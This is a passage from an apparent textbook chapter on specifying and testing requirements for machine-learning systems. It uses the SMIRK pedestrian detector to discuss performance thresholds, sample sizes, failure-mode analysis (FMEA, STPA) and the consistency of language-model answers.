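These priorities suit a prototype in a simulator. For a car on a real road, giving security a low priority would be hard to defend, because attackers can exploit weaknesses that a safety standard does not cover.

The word "performance" in the table is ambiguous. In ISO/IEC 25010, performance efficiency concerns speed and the use of resources. SMIRK's six "performance requirements" mostly concern accuracy and error rates, and only one sets a minimum speed, ten images a second. Machine-learning engineers use the word in both senses, so a specification should state which sense applies.

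A team can use a priority to decide where to focus its effort, but it cannot test a system against "fairness: high". For SMIRK, fairness mainly shaped the data requirements, which the developers linked in a matrix to the requirements they serve. If tests show that the component misses construction workers, the team can use the matrix to check whether a data requirement covered them and, if one did, whether the images met it.

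### What practitioners report

Habibullah and colleagues have published one of the fuller accounts of how people handle non-functional requirements at work. They interviewed ten practitioners in late 2020 and early 2021, then ran a survey that 42 people started. They analysed up to 30 of the responses, half of them from Sweden. Some interviewees did not know the term "non-functional requirement" but recognised the idea when shown a list of examples.

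Of the 27 people who answered the question, 25 agreed that non-functional requirements matter for the quality of a learned system. They agreed less about which ones matter most. Respondents from industry rated accuracy and reliability highest, averaging 4.67 out of 5, and fairness lowest, at 3.11. Those who worked in both industry and research rated fairness 4.38. Each group had only about ten people, so a few answers could account for much of the difference.

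The survey also asked which part of the system respondents set these requirements for. Of 29 respondents, 21 chose the whole system, five the model and three the data. Eight of the ten interviewees mentioned the model. The difference may be partly due to the question format, since interviewees could name several parts and survey respondents apparently had to pick one. But few people in either group mentioned data, where SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker began. About three-quarters of respondents had struggled to define non-functional requirements in at least some projects.

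Habibullah's thesis turns these findings into a five-step procedure. A team chooses and ranks the qualities, defines each one and decides which parts of the system it applies to, weighs conflicts between the qualities, decides how to measure them, and writes the requirements using a template. The steps are sensible, but the evaluation so far consists of interviews with four people, which cannot show whether the procedure leads to better systems.

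The research literature has no settled list of qualities either. De Martino and Palomba (2023), in *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 69 papers and found 30 non-functional requirements, which they sorted into six classes, and more than 23 challenges in dealing with them. Their review covers what researchers study, which can differ from what practitioners need. One practitioner in the 2023 interview study named "retrainability", the ability to train a model again on new data, as a new kind of requirement. When Habibullah and colleagues searched a large database of publications for that word, they found no papers. "Ethics" is a more familiar word, but the three researchers agreed no better than chance on which of 50 papers about it were relevant.

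*Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a more structured method at a Brazilian cybersecurity company building tools against online fraud. The team started from a list of 60 common concerns about objectives, users, infrastructure, models and data. It wrote separate work items for data and models, and set milestones for the model, each with its own measures and acceptance criteria. Such milestones let a team deploy an early model with modest accuracy and raise the requirement later.

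The developers, the company's business owner and the project lead responded well to the method, and those interviewed said it improved communication and showed earlier what was feasible. But the team found it hard to turn the general concerns into specific requirements and to estimate how long the machine-learning work would take. This was a single project, and the people who judged the method had taken part in it, so the difficulties they reported may be more informative than their praise.

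### When two qualities conflict

In the automated-driving interviews, Horkoff found that trade-offs were mostly between safety and another quality, and that people did not seem to treat trade-offs as a topic in their own right. But trade-offs can be explicit. A data scientist in finance told Vogelsang and Borg about deliberately restricting models so that people could understand how the inputs affected the result. Customers knew that these models predicted less well, but usually preferred them.

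SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images created a harder conflict. It improved reliability in one respect by cutting false positives, but it made recognition much less fair to the construction worker. The developers gave both reliability and fairness high priority, so their ranking can't resolve the conflict.

Teams often settle such conflicts by using a formula to combine several measures into one score and picking the model that scores highest. Borg and colleagues chose their detector this way, and one of their main lessons was that the whole team has to agree on the formula because it contains essential decisions about trade-offs. A single score makes progress easy to follow, but it also lets a large gain in one quality offset a serious loss in another, and that loss may fall entirely on one group of people.

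Separate limits, as in Alenezi's scheme, prevent this. SMIRK already had a limit of 7% on missed pedestrians within 50 metres and a limit of 0.1% on false positives per image within 80 metres. The limit on misses applied to all pedestrians together, so good results for most people could hide bad results for a few. A specification could settle the conflict like this:

1. *Within 50 metres, the pedestrian recognition component shall miss no more than 7% of pedestrians of each listed kind, including road workers.*
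2. *Within 80 metres, its false positives per image shall not exceed 0.1%.*
3. *If several versions meet both limits, the developers shall choose the one with the fewest false positives.*
4. *If no version meets both limits, the person responsible for safety shall decide whether to change the design, narrow the conditions of use or relax a limit, and shall record the reason.*

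## Writing performance requirements that can be tested

Two teams could test the same detector against a limit such as "no more than 7% of pedestrians missed" and reach opposite verdicts. One team might count every camera image as a case, while the other counts every person the car approaches. They might also test at different distances or stop after different numbers of trials. To prevent this, whoever writes the requirement has to settle such details before anyone sees a result.

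### What a complete clause contains

A complete performance clause fixes eight things:

- **Metric:** the quantity that testers calculate, with its formula.
- **Case:** what counts as one trial, such as an image, a person, a drive or a day of use.
- **Conditions:** the situations in which the limit applies, such as distances, speeds and light.
- **Threshold:** the value that separates a pass from a fail.
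- **Decision cut-off:** the confidence score at which the system acts.
- **Statistical confidence:** how sure testers must be that the true rate meets the threshold, and not only the rate in their sample.
- **Subgroups:** the kinds of people or situations that must each meet the threshold separately.
- **Time limit:** how quickly the system must produce its output.

Writers can put some of these in a test plan, provided that the requirement refers to it.

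### SMIRK's requirements and results

Borg and colleagues wrote six performance requirements and four robustness requirements for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition component. The performance requirements apply to pedestrians on or close to the road when the radar indicates less than four seconds to a collision. Engineers who had not helped build the model tested it on the verification data. The results below include the effect of the check for unfamiliar images. The speed result comes from simulated drives.

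| Requirement | Limit | Result | Unclear in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-PER-REQ1 | Accuracy of 93% within 80 m | 94.4% | The formula for accuracy |
| SYS-PER-REQ2 | At most 7% missed within 50 m | 3.2% | Whether each kind of pedestrian must meet it |
| SYS-PER-REQ3 | At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.015% | How many images should contain no pedestrian |
| SYS-PER-REQ4 | At most 1% of five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | 2.3% | Whether sequences may overlap |
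| SYS-PER-REQ5 | Position within 50 cm of the true one, within 80 m | Largest error 12.8 cm | Whether a single larger error is a failure |
| SYS-PER-REQ6 | At least ten images a second | Slowest image 0.05 seconds | Which computer runs the software |

The conditions are fairly clear. The 80-metre distance is about how far a car travels in four seconds at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h. The time limit is also clear, and SMIRK meets it easily. But none of the six requirements has a confidence level or separate limits for different kinds of pedestrian.

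SYS-PER-REQ4 shows how easily a threshold can change between a requirement and its test. The requirement says 99% of sequences must contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain more, but the developers' results tables use a limit of 3%. SMIRK's result was 2.3%, which passed the test but failed the requirement as written, though Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all the requirements. One of the two limits is presumably a mistake. Without the check for unfamiliar images, the result was 0.13%, which is within both limits.

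SYS-PER-REQ2 did not specify subgroups, which hid another failure. The component's miss rate for the construction worker within 50 metres has to be estimated, because the published breakdown by type of pedestrian covers all distances. In that range, the component missed a pedestrian in 2,927 images. The child accounted for 249 of these. The woman was missed 87 times at all distances, so she accounted for at most 87. That leaves at least 2,591 for the construction worker. All three pedestrians moved through the same scripted scenes, so each should appear in about a third of the 87,012 images with a pedestrian, or about 29,000. The construction worker's miss rate was therefore about 9%, above the 7% limit.

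The four robustness requirements apply within 50 metres. The component must perform as required in every situation in SMIRK's operating domain, and it must identify pedestrians "irrespective of" their upright pose, size and appearance. None of the four contains a number of its own, so the wording doesn't settle whether a miss rate of 9% for one figure and under 1% for the others is "irrespective of appearance". The component also missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view, which Borg and colleagues recorded as a known weakness. A testable version would limit the difference in miss rates, for example by requiring that the rate for any listed kind of pedestrian be no more than two percentage points above the overall rate.

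A component can also meet its requirements while the car still hits someone. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, but two ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking made almost no difference. SMIRK's top-level requirement covers only the start of braking. A limit on impact speed would bring it closer to what people on the road care about.

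### Why "accuracy of 93%" is unclear

When a model sorts images into categories, accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly. SMIRK's detector draws a box around a possible pedestrian, so testers first have to decide how closely that box must match the correct one. Borg and colleagues used a standard measure, intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They counted a box that scored 0.5 or more as a true positive and one that scored lower as a false positive. A higher threshold would have lowered the same detector's measured accuracy.

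The testers then have to decide what to divide by. Of the 158,066 verification images within 80 metres, 152,186 contained a pedestrian, and the component found 149,214 of them. The developers divided by all the images and got 94.4%, but dividing by only the images with a pedestrian gives 98.0%. Under the developers' formula, a perfect detector would score only 96.3%, because the other 5,880 images contain no pedestrian. If a later team raised the target to 97%, no detector could meet it on this data.

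The same choice lowers the reported miss rate. SMIRK's miss rate is 3.2% of all images within 50 metres, but 3.4% of those containing a pedestrian. The difference is small because the data contains few images without pedestrians. If half the images had contained nobody, the developers' formula would have roughly halved the reported miss rate with no change in the detector. It is best to replace "accuracy" in such a clause with "the share of images containing a pedestrian in which the component reports that pedestrian", which testers can calculate in only one way.

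The result also depends on the cut-off. The developers set it at a confidence score of 0.448, which gave 0.1% false positives per image on their development data. The rate was higher on new data, at 0.42% on the internal test set and 0.21% on the verification data. SMIRK met the limit only with the check for unfamiliar images. The 0.448 is part of the design, since another detector would need another value. The requirement should be that the builders fix the cut-off before the final test and use the same one in the finished product.

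Researchers who compare detectors often average the miss rate over a range of cut-offs. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) refines this average by sorting detection errors into types, and derives an upper bound for the cut-off. Borg and colleagues thought such averages needlessly complex for scenes with a single pedestrian. The averages also suit research better than requirements, because a car uses one cut-off, and a detector with a good average can perform poorly at that cut-off.

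### Why false positives are counted per image

A false positive rate is normally the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases where one could have occurred. For a medical test, the divisor is the number of healthy people tested. A pedestrian detector could wrongly draw a box around any pedestrian-free region of a camera image, and there is no natural way to count such regions, so Borg and colleagues divided by the number of images.

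This figure is hard to convert into a rate of ghost braking because the component examines images only when the radar reports an imminent collision. At ten images a second, 0.1% is one false positive for every 100 seconds of images examined, but the number per hour depends on how often the radar makes such a report.

The figure also depends on what the images show. Roughly half of the detector's 330 false positives within 80 metres were pyramids. That is about 0.1% of all the images but nearly 3% of those without a pedestrian, where a ghost could appear. The check then rejected every basic shape, and the 23 false positives that remained were badly fitting boxes around real people, not ghosts. A clause aimed at the hazard would limit unnecessary braking per hour of driving, and a supporting clause would limit false positives on images of non-pedestrian objects.

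### Why misses in a row need their own limit

A miss rate of 3% could mean that the component misses each person in one image out of 33, which would barely delay braking, or that it misses one person out of 33 in every image. The purpose of SYS-PER-REQ4 is to distinguish between these cases.

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) specifies that the detector in a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing may miss an object in no more than one of five images. The next component in the system ignores changes that last for a single image, so one isolated miss does no harm.

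SMIRK's results show that its misses did cluster. Within 80 metres, the component missed about 2% of pedestrians per image. If those misses had fallen at random, the share of five-image sequences with two or more would have been

1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.4%

The measured share was 2.3%, about six times as high. This is to be expected, because images a tenth of a second apart look nearly the same, and whatever caused a miss in one is usually still there in the next. SMIRK's developers also designed the check so that a rejected object stays rejected, which can turn one mistake into a long run of misses.

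### How many cases a test needs

Suppose testers try a component on *n* cases and it misses none. If its true miss rate were *p*, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 7%, they need enough cases to make this probability 5% or less when *p* is 7%:

0.93ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 42

A component that misses more than 7% would then have at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing. For a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995 cases. Dividing three by the limit gives roughly the same numbers, 43 and 3,000. If the component misses one case, the testers need 66 cases in all for the 7% limit and about 4,700 for the 0.1% limit. They have to decide in advance how many cases to run, because adding cases until the result looks good gives a poor component more than one chance to pass.

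By this measure, SMIRK's 92,592 images within 50 metres are far more than enough. But the calculation assumes that the cases are independent and representative of the situations in which people will use the system.

The images are not independent, because all the pedestrians in the verification data come from three figures, each moving through 616 scripted scenes. That makes 1,848 scenes, with an average of about 110 nearly identical images in each. The developers allowed for this when they split their development data, keeping images from the same sequence together. The reported results, however, count each image as a separate case and include no margins of error. If each scene counts as one case, there are still plenty of cases to test the 7% limit but too few to test the 0.1% limit.

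The sample is even smaller for estimating how well SMIRK handles new kinds of person, with only three cases. Even if it had handled all three perfectly, its failure rate on new kinds could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Another 100,000 images of the same three figures would not lower that limit.

If the test cases are unrepresentative, testers may get a very exact answer for the wrong situations, such as clear daylight in a simulator instead of a wet road in November. SMIRK's 25 simulated drives are also unrepresentative, because the developers chose them to cover as many combinations of speed, angle and distance as possible. This is a good way to find faults, but it does not give a failure rate. Even if the drives had been a random sample, 25 without a failure to brake would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 11%.

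### When most alarms are false

Even a correct error rate can mislead people about what an alarm means. Suppose a screening test has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of people who have a disease, and a specificity of 95%, so it clears 95% of people who do not. The prevalence, the share of people screened who have the disease, is 2%. Of 10,000 people, 200 are ill and the test flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 healthy people, which is 490. Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or 27%, are true. The general formula is:

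share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If the developers had tested on a set in which half the people were ill, 95% of the alarms would have been true. The test would be the same, but doctors who read that figure would trust the alarms far too much. SMIRK's data has an extreme form of this problem, because 97% of the verification images contain a pedestrian. Nearly every report of a pedestrian was correct, but that would have been true even with a fairly poor detector.

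A clause about the share of true alarms must therefore include the prevalence. Writers can instead set limits for sensitivity and specificity and record the expected prevalence as a domain assumption. For at least half the alarms in the example to be true, the specificity has to rise from 95% to about 98.2%.

### Where thresholds come from

SMIRK's 93% comes from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the assurance method that SMIRK's developers followed. AMLAS uses the figure only in an example of how to word a requirement and gives no reason for it. The developers adopted it after checking that SMIRK could reach it. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives a detection rate of over 99% as a usual safety expectation, which SMIRK's 98.0% would not meet.

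It is better to derive a threshold from the harm it should prevent. Gauerhof and colleagues required their detector to find pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, a distance they derived from braking. They assumed a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that takes off 20 km/h each second, and calculated that the car would stop in three seconds over around 50 metres. But 50 metres is how far a car travels in three seconds at a steady 60 km/h. A car that slows evenly to a stop averages 30 km/h and needs only about 25 metres. The threshold is still on the safe side, and because the reasoning is written down, other engineers can find and discuss the discrepancy, which they cannot do with the 93%.

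Engineers can derive acceptable error rates from hazards in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would accept one collision without braking in 10 million hours of driving, that a car gets onto a collision course with a pedestrian once in 100,000 hours, and that the driver fails to brake in one in five of these encounters. Driver and system may then both fail in at most one encounter in 100, so the system may fail in at most one in 20. This 5% limit applies to whole encounters, not individual images. It is only as accurate as the estimates behind it, and drivers may brake less often once they rely on the system, but each estimate is a domain assumption that somebody can check. The severity of each kind of error also matters. In an example from the AMLAS guidance, reading a 40 mph speed sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.

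Teams can also compare a system with existing practice. For cancer screening from X-rays, the guidance suggests setting error rates based on what human experts achieve and how much checking follows. A requirement that the system be no worse than current radiologists is easy to defend if patients are content with the present standard. The comparison is fair only if the software and the radiologists see the same cases, and it is impossible for a task that nobody has done before.

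Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used human performance to set exact thresholds. They showed about 2,000 people pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. Some pictures were unaltered, and others had frost, blur, noise or one of five other changes added. They measured each change on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1, and found the point at which people's answers became significantly worse. For frost that point was 0.84, so the requirement is that a model's accuracy must not fall when frost changes the picture by up to 0.84. A second requirement limits how often a model may change its answer, and testers can check it without knowing the right answers.

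Hu and colleagues tested 13 image models, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came very close. With added noise, for instance, one widely used model's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%. The two requirements revealed different faults. For one kind of image compression, a model ranked second of seven on accuracy but last on keeping its answers the same.

This would be a good way to make SMIRK's robustness requirements testable, but it has limits. The thresholds apply only to similar pictures. On a set of much smaller, blurrier images, the frost threshold was 0.61. The accuracy requirement is also relative, so a model that is right a third of the time on clear pictures can satisfy it by doing as well on frosty ones. A specification would need a minimum accuracy as well. A driver also has more than a fifth of a second to look at the road, so people may tolerate more frost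 than the experiment suggests.

### High averages and unreliable answers

SMIRK's detector always gives the same output for the same image, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A single average does not show how often this happens.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four that differ only in details such as names or layout. The researchers put each question to 18 models six times. They used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

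The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure, consistency, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences in single-try accuracy corresponded to large differences in consistency. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

Some drop is inevitable when one error in 16 counts as failure. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models did better than that because many of their errors fell on the same questions each time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong. The other half came from questions that it sometimes got right, which are the only ones where asking again helps.

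A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail another in the same family. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score was 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions had been unrelated. A tester who tries one wording therefore learns little about which others will fail.

These error rates don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong, although they tested mostly newer models. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, fewer than the best models, and nobody measured how consistent people were. People did best on questions about pictures, where the models did worst, so "as good as a person" would be a demanding requirement for counting objects in a photograph and a weak one for a logic puzzle.

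### A performance clause for a language model

A clause for a language model needs the same eight things, but some of them take a different form. The writers have to decide how many repeated runs and rewordings make up one case, and the right number depends on the use. If a person checks every answer, the single-try rate may be enough. A company that lets a model process invoices unattended needs to know how often the model fails on at least one of the runs or rewordings in a case.

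A performance requirement should include the model's settings among its test conditions. Many models have a setting for how much effort they put into reasoning before they answer. When Kelly and colleagues reduced this setting from high to low for Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about pictures. A result at one setting is therefore poor evidence of performance at another, and an average over both kinds of question would hide the difference between them.

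The metric has to cover cases where the model gives no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions were harmless, and this alone lowered the model's consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. For a medical chatbot, a refusal might be the right response to some questions, and the clause should list them. The clause should also specify who or what marks the answers. Kelly and colleagues used another language model, and when they had its marking checked, about 3% of the answers it had marked wrong were possibly right.

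For an assistant that reads the totals from photographed receipts, the clause might run:

*For at least 95% of receipts of each listed kind (printed, handwritten and creased), the assistant shall report the correct total in four out of four runs, each with a differently worded request. Each answer shall arrive within ten seconds. A refusal, a late answer or no answer counts as an error. Testers shall use the model version, instructions and reasoning setting planned for the product, and compare each total with one that two people have read independently. They shall show the result with 95% confidence on receipts drawn at random from those that customers send, counting each receipt as one case. They shall repeat the test whenever the version, instructions or setting changes.*

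This clause sets no cut-off for confidence scores because the assistant must always give a total. If the assistant could pass doubtful receipts to a person, the clause would also need to say when it should do so and limit how many it may pass on. The testers need 59 receipts of each kind if none fails, and 93 if one does. Running each receipt more often does not make up for having too few.

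## Specifying the ways a system can fail

A performance clause limits how often a system may fail, but very different failures can count the same under it. A receipt reader that gets 5% of receipts wrong might leave the totals on those receipts blank, or it might report ten times the right amount. A specification therefore also has to list the ways the system can fail and what should happen in each case.

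### Causes, failure modes, effects and hazards

Suppose SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images rejects a road worker in every image because the training images showed nobody in work clothes. That gap in the training images is the cause. The failure mode is what can be seen from outside the recognition component, which reports nobody when a person is on the road. The effect is that the car does not brake. The hazard is a car moving toward a person with only the driver to stop it. Harm follows if the driver doesn't brake either and the worker can't get out of the way.

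Writers should describe the failure mode without its cause, for the same reason that they leave the design out of a requirement. A new detector might overlook the worker for a different reason, and the entry would still apply. They also need to state which part of the system they mean, because "the car does not brake" is a failure mode of the car but an effect of the component's failure.

A list of failures does not cover every danger. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper from the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) points out that a system can also cause harm by doing exactly what its builders intended. The hospital algorithm, for example, predicted costs accurately but still passed over sick patients. The team therefore has to ask separately who could be harmed if the system works as specified.

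### What an entry needs

A failure-mode entry has six fields:

- Trigger: the situation or input that brings the failure about.
- Visible form: what the system does or fails to do, as seen from outside.
- Who can notice: the person or device that could detect the failure, and whether they could do so in time.
- Consequence: the harm that could follow, how bad it would be, and whether anyone could still prevent it.
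- Tolerated rate: how often the failure may happen, and under which conditions.
- Required response: what the system, its users and its developers must do when it happens.

It is easy to be too optimistic when filling in the third field. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes AI failures in medical terms, with causes, "pathologies" and symptoms. It warns that some pathologies have no visible symptom, because a wrong answer can look entirely plausible. The entry for such a failure should not rely on the operator to notice it, and should say that nobody can.

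### SMIRK's two hazards

Borg and colleagues rated SMIRK's two hazards for severity and controllability, which is how far the driver can still prevent the harm. The table combines their ratings with their requirements and test results. They assigned both hazards to the recognition component and left later designers to decide how the rest of the car should respond, so the last row contains suggestions.

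| Field | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A person on collision course who looks unlike the people in the training images, or who is partly outside the camera's view | An animal, traffic cone or other object on collision course that the detector takes for a person |
| Visible form | The car does not brake, or brakes late | The car brakes at full power with no pedestrian in its way |
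| Who can notice | The driver, but only by watching the road, because SMIRK gives no warning | Everyone in the car, once the braking has begun |
| Consequence | Very high severity, with a high risk of death; the driver can still brake | High severity, possibly death; the driver has no chance to counteract it |
| Tolerated rate | At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m, and at most 1% of five-image sequences with more than one miss within 80 m | At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m |
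| Required response | The driver brakes. If the driver brakes hard and SMIRK has not, the car stores the images for the developers | SMIRK releases the brakes once the radar reports nothing on collision course, and the car stores the images |

Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but it has the looser limit. Borg and colleagues adapted both limits from earlier research and did not calculate them from the ratings, though the difference makes sense if the driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking. The high controllability rating is generous, because SMIRK acts only in the last four seconds before a collision, when the drivers who most need it are those who have not seen the pedestrian.

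The severity of ghost braking depends on where the car is. Ghost braking could most obviously kill by causing a rear-end collision, but SMIRK's specified conditions include no other traffic. The severity rating therefore fits an ordinary road better than the empty road SMIRK was built for.

The evidence for the two entries is uneven too. SMIRK did not brake in any of 13 simulated drives towards a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid, or in 13 repeats with small random changes. No drive included an animal, though the developers name animals as a likely cause of ghost braking. They also switched off the check for unfamiliar images at distances under 10 metres, because it could not reliably tell cylinders from people at that range. An object that first appears at close range is therefore a separate trigger and needs its own test.

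Borg and colleagues followed an assurance method that requires developers to log how a system's outputs go wrong. SMIRK's log covers the weak check at close range, people partly out of view, and distant children. Beyond 80 metres, the component missed the child in 24% of images. The requirements don't cover that distance, so these misses violate none of them, but designers of other systems in the car would still need to know about them.

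### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers often fill in entries like these through failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which is common in aviation, car making and healthcare. It works forwards from the parts of a system to the harm they could cause. The procedure that Kaestner, in *Risk and Planning for Mistakes*, teaches to software students has five steps:

1. List the system's components.
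2. List the ways in which each component could fail. For a learned component, always include a wrong prediction.
3. Work out the hazardous effect of each failure on the whole system.
4. Decide how a person or device could detect the failure.
5. Choose a way to prevent it or limit the damage.

In one of Kaestner's examples, a self-driving car's perception component might fail to detect an object and risk a collision. A human operator, if there is one, might notice, and a second classifier might detect what the first misses. If the car's laser scanner breaks, a monitor could detect the fault and hand control to the driver.

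Kaestner concedes that "wrong prediction" is a very coarse failure mode and may be impossible to break down further. A team can still divide it by trigger, as SMIRK's testers did when they reported results separately for children, women, men, runners and people partly out of view. Dividing it by cause may be impossible, since nobody can read the causes from the model's parameters.

Many versions of FMEA add a score. The team ranks each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), with 10 the worst, so that a detection rank of 10 means the failure is almost impossible to detect. It multiplies the ranks to get a risk priority number:

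risk priority number = S × O × D

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team works on the highest numbers first.

With invented ranks, ghost braking might have a severity of 9, an occurrence of 2 and a detection rank of 1, because everyone would notice it. The product of these ranks is 18. A dashboard clock that sometimes shows the wrong time might have ranks of 2, 5 and 4, for a product of 40, so the team would fix the clock first.

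The ranks only put things in order, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Occurrence scales often make each rank several times as frequent as the one below, so doubling the rank can mean a hundredfold increase in failures. Engineers originally used the detection rank mostly to rate the chance of catching a fault before the product reached customers. In a running system, however, noticing a failure helps only if there is time to act, which there isn't with ghost braking.

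If a team knew the actual probability of a failure and the harm it would cause, it could validly multiply the two. A team that has only ranks should keep them separate and look at severity first. The American and German car industries moved in this direction in 2019, when their joint FMEA handbook replaced the product of the ranks with a table of priorities. The product has the same weakness as a single score used to choose a model, because a good rank in one column can hide a terrible one in another.

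### Starting from the loss

FMEA considers one component at a time. As Kaestner notes, it does not cover interactions between components, and accidents can happen even when every component works. At Warsaw, the braking logic did what its designers had specified, and an engineer checking each part of the aircraft for possible failures could easily have missed the danger.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works in the other direction. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be people or software, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could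 come about, including through wrong or missing feedback. For SMIRK's command to brake, the standard prompts give four cases:

- SMIRK does not brake when a pedestrian is on collision course.
- SMIRK brakes when no pedestrian is there.
- SMIRK brakes too late to prevent a serious injury.
- SMIRK stops braking too soon, for instance because it loses sight of the person.

The first two are the hazards Borg and colleagues found. The third covers the simulated drive in which SMIRK braked as early as its rules allowed and still hit a running pedestrian. No component had failed, so an FMEA would probably have no entry for it. STPA also treats the driver as a controller of the same brakes, so analysts ask what happens if drivers come to rely on SMIRK and brake later.

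STPA does not produce failure rates, is less useful for ordinary component failures, and depends on how well the analysts model the system. A team can use it to find hazards and dangerous interactions, then use FMEA to check how each component could contribute to them. Adelard similarly recommends examining an AI system through several models, including its architecture, its users' tasks and its control relationships, because each reveals different problems.

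### The objection that these tools assume random faults

Khlaaf argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI. Engineers designed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. A software fault is systematic, meaning it has a definite cause and remains until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf adds that the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so even careful design gives little assurance about its behaviour. She favours methods that examine the whole system, and names STPA as one that is needed.

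As Adelard observes, a component like SMIRK's detector always gives the same output for the same input. It does not wear out, and it has no "mean time between failures" that an engineer could look up.

Systematic faults still produce failures at some rate, though, because nobody controls which inputs arrive. SMIRK's recognition component missed the construction worker far more often than the other two figures. The same component would therefore fail more often on a road with many road workers than on a road with none, so its failure rate depends on its surroundings as well as its design. Adelard likewise concludes that a description of the operating environment has to include how common the different inputs are as well as their limits.

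The objection therefore rules out treating a learned component's failure rate as a fixed property of the part, but engineers can still list failure modes, triggers and effects, because doing so requires no assumption about randomness. Kaestner's table has no column for rates. Khlaaf's own template has the same difficulty with likelihood. One of its sample entries concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represented some groups. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, the effect is a higher risk of missed cancers, and the risk rating is "2B", meaning critical and probable. Khlaaf leaves how to determine that probability to future research.

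The distinction matters most for backup systems. If two hardware sensors each fail 3% of the time, independently, both fail together only 0.09% of the time. Two detectors trained on the same images may both miss the same road worker, in which case the second adds almost nothing. Kaestner warns that several models may learn the same mistakes. An entry that lists a second classifier as the remedy should therefore require testing it on cases the first one misses.

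### Searching for failures with REAL

One advantage of systematic faults is that developers can search for the situations that cause them, because a situation that makes the system fail once will often make it fail again. Bennaceur and colleagues built their framework, REAL ("Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail"), around this kind of search.

The developers first write a grammar, a set of rules for combining an actor, an environment and a behaviour into a scenario, such as a child crossing from the left in fog. A program generates many scenarios and runs them in a driving simulator. It favours those in which the car collides, brakes late or brakes unnecessarily, and combines and alters them to produce more. The search can find failures only in scenarios that the grammar can produce. The published experiments vary the weather and people's size, clothing, direction and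 distance, but include no dogs, cyclists or people who fall over.

Next, the developers set aside failures that occurred outside the conditions in which the system is meant to work, or in physically impossible scenes. Bennaceur and colleagues excluded extreme fog but kept fog at 50% of the simulator's scale, because drivers do encounter such weather. When developers exclude a failure in extreme fog, they still need to state a limit on visibility. They may be tempted to dismiss an awkward failure by declaring it out of scope, so it would be wise to have somebody else approve each exclusion.

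The developers then group the remaining failures and give each group a name, such as "PedestrianSizeTooSmall". REAL calls these obstacles. In terms of the relation between domain assumptions, specification and requirement, an obstacle O is a condition that arises in the failing scenario and rules out the requirement:

D(θ), S ⊨ O and O ⇒ ¬R

Here θ stands for the details of the scenario, ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". "Implies" is stronger than the experiments justify. Fog, for example, made failure more likely but only occasionally delayed the detection of adults. Naming the obstacles is still useful because it helps developers identify what to change. A child too small for the detector is within the intended conditions, so the developers need to improve the system. Bad weather also casts doubt on the assumption that pedestrians are visible.

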